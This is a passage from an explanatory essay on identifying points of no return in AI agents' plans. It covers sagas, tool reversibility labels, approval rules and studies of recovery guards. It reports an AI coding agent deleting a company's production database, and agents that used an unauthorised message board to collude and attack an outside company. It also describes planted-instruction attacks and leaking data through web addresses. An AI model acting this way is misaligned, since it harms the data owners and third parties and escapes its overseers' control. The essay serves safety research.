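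The number of customers matters as well. If each automatic refund independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding, about 60 of the 12,000 will fail. The chance that all of them succeed is effectively zero, so once the agent has charged all the cards, it can no longer reach a destination defined as "every customer refunded automatically". It can almost certainly still reach one that allows up to 100 refunds by hand. Before the agent starts charging, the shop should therefore decide how many exceptions its staff can handle.

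A recovery with several steps is also less reliable than any one of them. If five independent steps each work 95 per cent of the time, all five work only 77 per cent of the time. Kang and colleagues give a sequence of undo steps the score of its weakest step. Their scores measure how recoverable each step is, not how likely it is to succeed, and reading them as probabilities would overstate the chance that the whole sequence works.

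### Sagas and pivots

Database engineers have dealt with half-finished plans since at least the 1980s. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, in which either all of them take effect or none do. But a transaction that runs for hours holds up everyone else who needs the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Either every step completes, or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

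Compensating for a step does not remove all of its effects. arc42's *Saga pattern*, an entry in a software-engineering reference, notes that audit records remain, and so does anything other people saw before the compensation. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that restoring the old values is not enough if another transaction has already read the new ones. Cancelling that transaction as well may force more cancellations. In the billing plan, the shop's accountant might use the first day's charges in a tax return, and a refund would not correct the return.

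Some steps cannot be compensated at all, and Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed a kind of transaction that could mix them with steps that can. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, use three classes, which they credit to earlier work by Mehrotra and others:

- A compensatable step has a later action that offsets it, such as returning money to an account after a withdrawal.
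- A retriable step is certain to succeed if the system keeps trying. A deposit is retriable because a bank account usually has no upper limit.
- A pivot is neither. Paying for a non-refundable plane ticket cannot be offset, and no number of attempts will help if the flight is full.

To ensure it ends in a consistent state, the system runs the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the pivot "the point of no return in the saga", because after it the system must complete every remaining step.

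The pivot takes the plan out of the recoverable set for going back, which is acceptable only if the plan is already in the recoverable set for finishing. In the billing plan, the pivot is the end of the recovery window on day 30. Reconciliation comes five days later, and it is not usefully retriable, since repeating a failed reconciliation gives the same result. If the shop then finds that the export left out some customers, it can no longer go back, and it may be unable to finish correctly either, because the only complete records were in the old database.

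A step's class can also depend on what other people do. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a transfer puts $100 into an account. Taking the money back would offset the deposit unless someone has already spent it and the account cannot go below zero. Similarly, if the shop uses the $480,000 to pay suppliers, it may be unable to repay customers even though the payment system still allows refunds.

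How easily a payment can be reversed depends on how it was made and whether the money has been collected. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible and a mistaken email as something a correction can compensate for. But a shop can usually refund a card payment it has collected, while it may have no way to recover a bank transfer sent to a stranger. According to *Reverse a payment* (2024), in the documentation of the payment company Checkout.com, a reversal voids a payment that the customer's bank has only authorised and refunds one that the shop has captured, or collected. "Charge cards" is therefore two steps, authorisation and capture, and authorisation is easier to reverse.

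### Repairing the plan

The shop can still recover after reconciliation if

day of deletion + days of retention ≥ day of the check + days needed to decide and restore

In the original plan, the left side is 0 + 30 and the right side is 35 + 2, so the window is seven days too short. The shop can change any of the terms.

| Change | Window closes | Check must arrive by | Check arrives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
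| None | Day 30 | Day 28 | Day 35 | 7 days late |
| Delete a week later | Day 37 | Day 35 | Day 35 | None |
| Keep the deleted database for 60 days | Day 60 | Day 58 | Day 35 | 23 days |
| Delete on day 36, after the check | Day 66 | Day 64 | Day 35 | 29 days |
| Reconcile a sample on day 3 | Day 30 | Day 28 | Day 3 | 25 days |

Deleting after the check is probably the best repair. If the shop only lengthened the retention period, it would have to rely on a restoration that it may never have tried. If it waits until day 36 to delete, the old database is still there when the first statement arrives, and the 30 days of retention still protect against faults that show up later. The shop has to pay for the storage and look after a second copy of its customers' data for five more weeks. If privacy rules or a contract forbid that, it will have to find a way to check sooner.

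An early sample takes little work but often misses rare faults. If the export has damaged the records of 120 customers, a random sample of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it has damaged only 12, the chance is about 18 per cent. The sample is good for finding systematic errors before they affect everyone, but it cannot replace the full reconciliation.

Reordering the other steps also helps. A better plan might be:

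1. Export the records and compare the number of customers and the total owed with the old database.
2. Create the accounts.
3. Tell 200 customers about the change, switch them, charge them and reconcile their payments.
4. Email everyone else and switch them over.
5. Authorise the remaining payments, compare the total with the amount owed, and only then capture the money.
6. Reconcile the full month on day 35.
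7. Delete the old database.

If the new provider's system has a fault that affects everyone, the third step exposes it after at most $8,000 in refunds instead of $480,000, and before the shop has misinformed the other 11,800 customers. A wrong total in the fifth step leads to cancelled authorisations rather than refunds. The agent still carries out every action in the original plan, but it learns more before each one that is hard to reverse. Zhai and colleagues likewise suggest restructuring workflows to defer irreversible steps.

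Delaying an irreversible step is worthwhile only if the shop will learn something in the meantime that could change its decision. During the delay, the shop has to run two billing systems, and customers who change their card details may update only one of them.

### Why pausing halfway may be unsafe

A plan can pass through states in which it is dangerous for an unsure agent to stop and ask a person. If an agent moving a shop's billing to a new provider pauses after turning off the old one but before turning on the new one, the shop receives no money. If it turns on the new one first and pauses before turning off the old one, both may charge the same customers when their scheduled billing runs begin at midnight. This can happen without any mistake by the agent, because the billing runs start even if it is waiting for an answer.

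Planning researchers model outside occurrences that the agent cannot control as events. In an example in lecture slides from the Czech Technical University in Prague (2021), an underwater vehicle collects resources in an area that ships cross, and a ship that hits the vehicle destroys it. The slides define a safe state as one from which no sequence of events leads to a dead end. The vehicle can therefore wait safely anywhere that ships cannot go. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilat (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, generate plans that limit the number of consecutive unsafe actions, so that the agent moves between safe states without staying long in unsafe ones.

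The original billing plan has a safe stopping place after the second step, when the old provider is still billing everyone and the new accounts are idle. The next is when the new provider is billing correctly and the old one has stopped. The agent should therefore get any approvals it needs before it begins the switch, and should have the authority to switch back if something fails partway through. Requiring a manager's consent between turning off one provider and turning on the other would make the switch more dangerous if the manager were asleep.

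Time limits make waiting risky even when nothing else is happening. Suppose someone notices odd totals on day 25, and the shop suspends the migration for a week to investigate. By the time it has an answer, on day 32, the hosting company has erased the database. The shop has passed a point of no return by being cautious, much as the 757's crew used up their fuel waiting for the fog to lift. The shop should first have asked the hosting company to extend the retention period, or restored the database immediately and investigated afterwards.

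### What to write beside each step

The people who approve a plan need this information next to the step it concerns, in a form that a program can check. For the deletion in the original plan, the annotation might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safe destination | Old provider bills all 12,000 customers from complete records |
| Way back | Restore the database, copy later changes from the new provider, switch back, correct the emails, refund charges |
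| Window | Day 0 to day 30 |
| Time needed | One day to notice and decide, one day to restore |
| Decision deadline | Day 28 |
| First check that would reveal missing charges | Full reconciliation on day 35 |
| Authority | Database administrator, shop manager, and finance manager for refunds above $1,000 |
| Cost and lasting effects | Up to $480,000 in refunds, plus fees; customers have received two contradictory emails |
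| Evidence that the way back works | None; nobody has tried restoring this database |
| Effect of a pause | The recovery window keeps running |

A program can compare the deadline with the date of the check and reject the step without understanding billing, but it cannot verify that the entries are true. This is why the evidence line matters, particularly since Microsoft warns that compensating transactions can fail and leave a system in an inconsistent state. An agent that writes its own annotations may also describe a way to undo the step that sounds plausible but does not exist. It is safer for the program to read windows and permissions directly from the hosting company's or payment provider's current settings.

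The agent also has to update the annotations as it works, just as flight crews recalculate their fuel. If the emails go out three days late or the old provider moves up the account's closing date, the deadlines for later steps change. The entries also depend on where the step falls in the plan. On day 36, after a clean reconciliation, the same delete command removes a copy that the shop probably no longer needs, so most of the lines in the table would be different.

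## Reversibility labels for AI agents and what tests found

The annotation for the database deletion had ten entries, but the labels on agents' tools are much shorter in practice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no hints to it. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post by the standard's maintainers, explains the hints and how a client, the program that runs the agent, can use them.

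| Hint | What it tells the client | If the author leaves it out | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves its surroundings unchanged | Assume it makes changes | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Whether its changes can destroy something or only add to it | Assume it can destroy | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Whether calling it again with the same inputs is safe | Assume it is not | Retry after a failure |
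| Open-world | Whether it deals with outside people or systems | Assume it does | Distrust what comes back |

The defaults are cautious, but many authors omit the hints and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action, who can, or how long they have. In the billing plan, the delete command has the same hint on day 0 as on day 36, after the reconciliation. The email tool only adds messages, so its author could fairly mark it as non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the emails. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a post on a software vendor's site, describes a proposed additional hint for whether an action's effects can be undone.

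The hints may also be false, since anyone who writes a malicious tool can mark it as read-only. Under the standard, clients should therefore trust hints only from sources they trust. For guarantees, the maintainers advise developers to use firmer controls, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

### Four classes and five

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An idempotent action changes nothing outside the agent, and an action counts as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively expensive. (MCP uses "idempotent" differently. Setting a customer's billing date to the 1st is idempotent under MCP because doing it twice has no further effect, but it still overwrites the old date.)

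They use the classes to deal with users who change their minds while an agent is working. When a new instruction arrives, their program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. It returns to the point just before that action, compensates for what it can, and plans again from there.

To test this, the researchers gave agents three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as arranging travel, and had an AI model score the results from 1 to 5. Their program averaged 3.07 and restarting from scratch averaged 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. But restarting discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for their program. The researchers assigned the classes to the simulated tools themselves, so the test shows how useful correct labels can be but doesn't measure how hard it is to label tools correctly.

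Zhai and colleagues also calculate a "reversibility ratio" for a task before it starts, which is the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If four of the six billing tools qualify, the ratio is 0.67. The ratio comes close to labelling a whole plan in advance, but it ignores the order in which the tools are used. Moving the deletion after the reconciliation, the best repair for the billing plan, would leave the ratio at 0.67.

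*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, each with a suggested rule about asking for approval. The last column applies the paper's definitions to the billing plan.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Read the customer records |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
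| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Charge a card that the agent may refund |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Delete the database, which only the administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without approval | Email the customers |

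An action counts as R1 only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Like the recoverable set, the class therefore depends on who is acting. Charging a card is R2 if the refund would fall within the agent's $1,000 limit and R3 if it would need the finance manager.

A tool's class can depend on its inputs. A database query that begins with the word SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call functions that change data, so Waghmare and Sufi don't accept the word alone as proof that a query is harmless. Their software assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise.

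Zhai and colleagues classify sending an email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible because people have read the message. Both labels are reasonable for their purposes, since Zhai and colleagues want to know whether the agent can still meet a revised request, and Waghmare and Sufi want to know whether it can take back what it did. An organization should pick one scheme, because an agent using labels from both would ask for approval inconsistently.

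### How far the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 real tools with help from AI, and could compare their labels for 481 of them with the tools' own MCP hints. To do this, they translated each set of hints into a class, such as R0 for read-only tools and R4 for other open-world tools. The translated hints differed from their labels for 118 of the 481 tools, about a quarter.

Most of the agreement came from the easy cases. The hints matched for 92 per cent of the 303 tools that Waghmare and Sufi considered to have no effect, but for only 47 per cent of the 178 that they thought changed something. The hints can never produce R2, because no combination of them means that a later action can compensate.

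For 61 tools, the difference would change whether a client asked for approval. Relying on hints would add approval requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled ten of those 20 tools irreversible, but the tools' hints marked them as read-only. The researchers' labels are drafts, so some of them may be wrong too.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, chosen to include all those labelled R1 or R2. He declined to rate two for lack of information. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. He worked out only the first nine individually and approved the rest in batches from an AI's proposals. A blind review by several independent people could have given better or worse results.

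The sample included 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but the review gave that label to only two tools. Much of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider might see a change, and whether the agent could restore the earlier state without help. The answers depend on where a tool is used, so a single label for each tool name can't cover every case. R1 is the only class that lets an agent make changes without asking, so a tool wrongly labeled R1 lets the agent make changes it should have asked about.

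### How often the agent would have to ask

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether more precise labels would reduce interruptions. They took 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, and counted the actions that would have required approval under different rules. In 1,209 runs the agent had a harmless task, and in the other 949 it encountered planted instructions designed to make it misbehave. Only 47 of these attacks succeeded, and the researchers could trace 29 of those to a particular action.

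| Rule | Approvals in the harmless runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask for R2 and above, and track what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The five classes led to nine more approvals than the simple rule of asking before any change. Either rule would have interrupted the agent about 1.6 times per harmless run. The agent completed 770 of the harmless tasks, but under the five classes it could have finished only 119 of them without asking anyone.

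Part of the reason is probably that few actions that change anything are R1. Of the 536 classified tools, 203 change something, and only 31 of those are R1. The test also gave the agent no pre-approved budget, so every R2 action required approval. A shop that let its agent make small refundable charges without approval would see fewer requests than these figures suggest.

The system caught the extra attacks because it tracked what the agent had read. Once the agent has read any data, the system treats every action that could send data outside as R4. This includes opening a web page, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the web address. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the system caught 18 attacks, no more than the simple rule did, so the improvement came from guarding against leaks rather than from better judgments about what can be undone.

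### Restoring a file can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery methods worked. In one experiment, an agent made a mistaken edit to a file, and a colleague then added to a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both the mistake and the colleague's work in all four versions of the file. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

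Databases had the same problem. Deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database to its original state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, a common undo command removes the latest saved change. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's change from the record and kept the agent's.

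A test that only compares the restored state with the original would count the first two of these recoveries as successes. A label should therefore state what must stay unchanged for the recovery to be safe, for example, that nobody else has edited the file.

Recovery can also depend on details that tool labels don't include. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, they could recover the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. The researchers had labelled closing a tab R3, which is too strict for some of these cases and too lenient for others.

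### Searching for a way back

POLAR, the software guard that Kang and colleagues built, checks each undo step it finds in its hand-written list against the current database and then scores it. A step that exactly reverses another gets a score equal to w, the list author's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. A step that only compensates for another gets

score = w × (1 − loss)

where the loss reflects what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. A step that nothing can undo scores zero. POLAR refuses the action if the weakest step scores below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

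Suppose w is 0.9 for cancelling a booking. With a loss of 0.05, the score is 0.855 and the agent may book, but with a loss of 0.15, the score is 0.765 and POLAR blocks the booking. Whoever writes the list sets w and the loss by judgment, so the score's three decimal places overstate its precision.

The researchers tested the POLAR guard with six AI models acting as customer service agents for a simulated airline, retailer and telecoms company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company, with and without POLAR. Each run's reward measures how well the agent completed the task. The first column of figures gives the mean airline reward without POLAR, and the other columns give the change with it.

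| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, change | Retail, change | Telecoms, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

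Mean reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, and several of the small changes could be due to chance. The four weaker models clearly did better on airline tasks, while the two stronger ones did worse on airline and retail tasks. All six are well behind the leading models of 2026, so the results give little reason to expect POLAR to raise a leading model's reward.

It is also unclear whether POLAR's search for ways to reverse a change produced the airline gains. The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B with a version of POLAR that recognised only exact reversals. The airline's tools offer no exact reversals, so this version refused almost every change the agent proposed. It raised the mean reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent may simply do better on these tasks when it is prevented from changing bookings.

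Other systems focus on recovering after a failure. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM applies the saga idea to AI agents by preparing compensating actions when it builds a workflow and running them in reverse order if something goes wrong. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, saves a checkpoint before each attempted repair and undoes the repair if the system gets worse. Kang and colleagues did not test STRATUS, but they tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM. The adaptation raised the mean reward in 7 of the 18 combinations, and on airline tasks it helped the same four weaker models and hurt the same two stronger ones. The original SagaLLM might do better or worse.

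### Why reward does not measure prevented harm

Many of POLAR's refusals in the retail tests concerned returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which are hard to undo but which customers legitimately request. POLAR estimates whether an action can be undone but does not account for whether the customer wants it.

Suppose an agent is about to make 20 wrong cancellations and 30 legitimate returns, each in a separate task, and a guard blocks all 50. The 20 customers keep their bookings, but if the agent still can't do what they wanted, those tasks fail with or without the guard. Blocking the returns turns 30 successes into failures, so the mean reward falls even though the guard prevented 20 harmful actions. The mean reward can also rise when the guard prevents no serious harm, because blocking a minor error may let the agent finish a task.

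To measure prevented harm, researchers would have to judge which blocked actions the customer had authorised and which would have caused harm. Nobody did this for POLAR's 1,745 refusals. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many refusals were mistaken, or whether POLAR is safer than a guard that blocks everything.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, counted harmful actions directly. Their system protects the notes that agents share, since a wrong note could lead an agent to issue a refund. A new note is a draft until it passes checks on its evidence, dates and consistency with other notes. An agent cannot take an irreversible action while a draft that is not in its current snapshot of the notes is awaiting those checks.

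The researchers tested MemTX and eight alternatives on 24 simulated refund cases and counted an irreversible action based on wrong information as harm. MemTX caused no harm with any of five AI models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five, the alternative that had matched MemTX at completing tasks caused harm in a quarter of the cases. The researchers wrote the cases to include the faults that MemTX addresses, so the cases were not a random sample. Even if they had been, no harm in 24 cases would still be compatible with a true harm rate of up to 14 per cent.

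MemTX failed in one kind of harder case, where the agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording its source, then acted on the summary. All nine systems failed every such case because they could check only the sources the agent had declared. MemTX also gives each tool a fixed label as reversible or irreversible. Li and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot represent a refund that becomes final when the payment settles, so it would miss the kind of deadline the billing plan depends on.

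### When developers require confirmation

The MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommends that a human always be in the loop when a model uses tools, but leaves how to do this to whoever builds the client. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, uses the four hints to decide when to ask for approval.

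The maintainers' post describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of the hints. If an agent tries to run a delete command while cleaning up old files, the client can list the files and wait for the user to agree. But most clients treat a tool as trusted once the user installs it, and the maintainers knew of none that showed the hints in the approval prompt. The user may therefore have less information about the action than the client does.

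Developers who build autonomous agents tend to find confirmations a nuisance and rely on isolation instead, while large companies want more detailed labels. About 17 per cent of users of GitHub's MCP tools turn on read-only mode.

Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval of R2, R3 and R4 actions by default. For R0 and R1 it keeps the client's existing rules, so the agent may still have to ask before taking an action labelled harmless. POLAR can ask the user "Do you confirm?" instead of refusing, but Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for this option. Their software looks for words of consent in the user's recent messages, and they had not tested whether it could recognise a refusal in other languages.

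The rules must also specify what the agent does after someone says no. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates responses that let the agent carry on, such as retrying or replanning, from those that stop it, such as handing the problem to a person. The distinction matters halfway through the billing switch, when simply stopping is unsafe.

### Can anyone predict the point of no return?

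No published study seems to have labelled every step of an agent's plan in advance and then checked the labels by attempting recovery, or to have tested whether AI models can predict the step after which recovery will fail. The systems above judge one action at a time, except for the reversibility ratio, which does not identify a specific step.

The closest work is a retrospective study of failures, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent tried to fix 150 real software faults. The researchers took 47 of its failed attempts, recreated the computer's state at various steps, and let the agent continue many times from each step. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the chance of success from that step.

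They defined the point of no return as the first step at which they could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was no higher than 15 per cent, provided the same held at every later step measured. Finding this point and measuring how the chance of success declined took an average of 331 continuations per failed attempt. This is feasible for a coding task on an isolated computer, but not for a task such as emailing a shop's 12,000 customers, where each continuation could send real emails.

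The researchers then asked four AI models to read each failed attempt and mark the first mistake. In 188 answers, the models marked a step 162 times. Only seven of those marks were on the step where the chance of success fell most, and 43 came after the point of no return. A person with a software background marked 23 steps in a smaller set, and ten of those came after the point of no return.

The models' failure to find the exact step is partly excusable, because the chance of success declined gradually in 30 of the 47 failures. When the researchers simulated repeating their own measurements, they found the same decisive step only 28 per cent of the time. But the late marks are discouraging, because the models could see the whole attempt, and a model that has to predict the point of no return from a plan would have less information.

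Shen and colleagues use "point of no return" in a narrower sense than pilots do. After it, the agent is unlikely to succeed if it continues, but it can still start again. In 35 of the 47 failures, the largest fall in its chance of success came before or at its first edit, usually when it adopted a wrong explanation of the fault. In most of these cases, every file was still unchanged. The researchers restarted the agent from scratch, with its remaining steps, when their measurements favoured it. The agent then succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 per cent if it had continued.

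*PlanBench-XL* (2026) uses "irrecoverable" in a similar way. In its tests of agents with large collections of tools, "irrecoverable drift" accounted for 72 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures and 71 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. These agents made some progress, took a wrong step and rarely got back on course, but recovery was not necessarily impossible.

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) comes closer to forecasting. It uses failed runs to produce short predictions of what an action will lead to, which must rely only on what someone could have anticipated at that step. But the predictions cover trouble in general, such as a wasted step, rather than whether the agent can still recover.

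Researchers could test prediction directly by combining these methods. They would give a model a plan such as the billing migration, with the restoration periods and refund limits, and ask it to name the last step from which the shop could still reach a stated safe destination. They would then carry out the plan in a simulation, stop after each step, and try to recover. Some runs should include a late fault report or a new customer who joins during the migration, because a prediction that holds only when nothing else changes would be little use to the shop.

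## Does the comparison between takeoffs and AI plans hold?

Until someone runs a test of that kind, the case for marking points of no return in AI plans rests largely on a comparison with operations that already mark them. Set out in full, the comparison with takeoffs has five premises:

1. People can calculate the limit before the operation starts.
2. They can observe how close the operation is to the limit.
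3. They have tested the abort.
4. A warning reaches them before the decision deadline.
5. The operation follows the plan.

The conclusion is that marking the limit in advance improves decisions. Even if all five premises are true, it follows only if people act on the mark, and they often don't. In 55 per cent of the overruns in the FAA's collection, the crew began to stop at a speed above V1.

### How well takeoffs fit

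Manufacturers measure stopping performance in flight tests, crews work out V1 before the aircraft moves, and the airspeed indicator shows them how close they are to it. People still make mistakes, and the FAA attributes roughly 15 per cent of the overruns to poor preflight preparation, including loading errors. The cockpit recording from the 1989 LaGuardia accident contained no speed callouts.

Pilots are warned of many faults in time to stop, but they cannot detect a jammed elevator until they try to raise the nose. V1 is still useful for most faults that appear too late to stop, because the aircraft should still be able to fly.

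Crews on a runway also have few ways to deviate from the plan, though they sometimes need to. In one case in the FAA's guide, a captain tried to stop but could not pull a stuck thrust lever back to idle. The aircraft was light and gaining speed quickly, so he pushed the other lever forward and took off. The flight ended with a normal single-engine landing. The FAA presents this as good judgment in a situation no training had covered.

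Accident records do not establish that a marked limit helps, even for takeoffs. Every crew in them had a V1, so there is no comparison group without one. The NLR (2010) study compares the years before and after a training programme, which doesn't test the effect of having a V1. The records do support the narrower claims that crews often begin to stop too late, that a wrong input can make a correct procedure fail, and that gradually developing faults delay decisions. The main reason to trust V1 is the stopping calculation, which predicts where an aircraft that brakes late will stop. That calculation has no direct equivalent for a plan made of emails, payments and deletions, so the case for marking a limit in such a plan rests on analogy until someone measures the benefit.

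### Calculating the limit beforehand

Nobody certifies software services the way regulators certify aircraft, so a shop that wants to know how long it has to undo a deletion must rely on the provider's documentation, which may describe only one of several ways to delete.

This happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted its production database in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made in its web dashboard. But the agent used Railway's programming interface, where the same deletion took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog. A label reading "48 hours" would have been accurate only for a deletion made in the dashboard.

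Zhai and colleagues are more optimistic about calculating in advance, because their reversibility ratio depends only on the tools. However, they leave elapsed time out of the agent's state because they say it plays no role in decisions to roll back, whereas it matters a great deal to those decisions in the billing plan.

The best reply to these doubts is that the owner of a software service can move the point of no return, whereas an airline can't lengthen a runway. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its interface so that customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion, whichever way they make it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also recovered the lost data. The deletion was therefore not physically final, but PocketOS could not have planned on the recovery because it depended on Railway. Someone annotating a plan should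 use the recovery period the provider guarantees for the exact command, and assume there is none if the provider doesn't guarantee one.

With that caution, people can calculate limits for steps whose time windows a provider has set, but not for steps whose effects depend on other people, such as sending an email, where the effect depends on how soon customers act on it.

### Watching progress towards the limit

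A supervisor can normally see which steps an agent has completed from the log of its tool calls, but the log does not show what everyone else has done in the meantime. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that changed the same group of computers and left it in a state that could not have resulted if either agent had finished before the other began. The paper proposes that an agent find the few actions it based on an outdated value and redo only those. This works for a settings file, but an agent that has emailed the wrong total can only send a correction.

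Approvals go out of date too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an owner who withdraws approval for a software release while the agent is still preparing it. The files haven't changed, so a check of their version passes and the release goes ahead. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval was still in effect after the facts it depended on had changed, and in the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

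The remedy is to check again at the moment of execution. Programmers call the weakness "time of check to time of use", and *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that agents are prone to it because they interleave reasoning with separate tool calls. The paper's countermeasures include rewording prompts, monitoring the state and fusing tools. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12 to 8 per cent.

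Santos-Grueiro puts the check inside the service that carries out the action, so that nothing can change between the check and the action. In tests with coding agents, a service that checked only the files published all twelve releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn, while the protected service published none. The protection added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

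A service could recheck reversibility in the same way. Kang and colleagues already score some undo steps at zero unless a stated condition holds in a current snapshot of the database. For the billing plan, the condition would be that the hosting company can still restore the old records. But this check protects only against changes that its author thought to list, and only if the agent's action goes through the service that runs the check.

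### Testing the abort

Software recovery is easier to test safely and repeatedly than a flight abort. NASA never flew a return-to-launch-site abort, partly because the test could have killed the crew. A shop can copy its database, delete the copy and restore it as often as it likes. If 30 independent restorations all succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still nearly 10 per cent. After 300 without a failure, the limit falls to about 1 per cent.

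But rehearsals on a copy are informative only if the copy resembles the real system at the time of the operation. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery in Git, the documented way to undo a saved change worked in ordinary cases. But if the agent had saved its change partway through merging two versions, the undo restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Someone who had rehearsed only the ordinary case would have called the step restorable, as Waghmare and Sufi did in their draft label. In another test, the database tool made each update permanent before returning, so the standard command for cancelling an unfinished update had nothing to cancel.

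People can answer part of this objection by rehearsing awkward cases and by writing recovery steps that stop when conditions have changed. Waghmare and Sufi tried an undo that ran only if a database record still held the value the agent had written. If someone else had since changed the record, the undo left the newer value in place. If their software could not save a copy of a file before editing it, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. They did not test what happens when someone else makes a change during the recovery.

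Aircraft manufacturers allow for a similar gap between tests and real use by adding the distance covered in two seconds at V1 to the certified distance. A shop might similarly allow twice the time its slowest rehearsal took, although there are no accident data for working out the right allowance.

Other steps cannot be rehearsed at all. The shop can test its mailing system by sending the email to ten staff, but this reveals little about how 12,000 customers will respond.

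### Getting a warning in time

Nine seconds is too short for most people to notice what an agent is doing, understand it and intervene. The actual time available is even shorter, because a delete command has no equivalent of the takeoff roll. The database is intact before the agent sends the command and may be gone a moment later, so the check has to happen before the command is sent.

People can't check everything. If an agent asks before every change, they may stop reading its requests carefully. An approval can also go out of date while the agent waits to use it.

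It is often better to delay the effect and let the agent continue. With a 48-hour recovery period, people would have had two days to respond to the PocketOS deletion instead of none. But that period wouldn't help with the billing plan's missing charges, which don't show up until day 35.

Agents can also receive warnings. Santos-Grueiro tested five AI models whose instructions stated the rule about authorisation. When they received timely notice that an approval had changed, three avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A shop should therefore send the agent a warning rather than rely on it to check for changes.

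### Keeping to the plan

An annotation covers only the steps in the plan. If an agent does something else, nobody has worked out in advance whether the action is reversible.

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents departed from their instructions during tests on computer security tasks. OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

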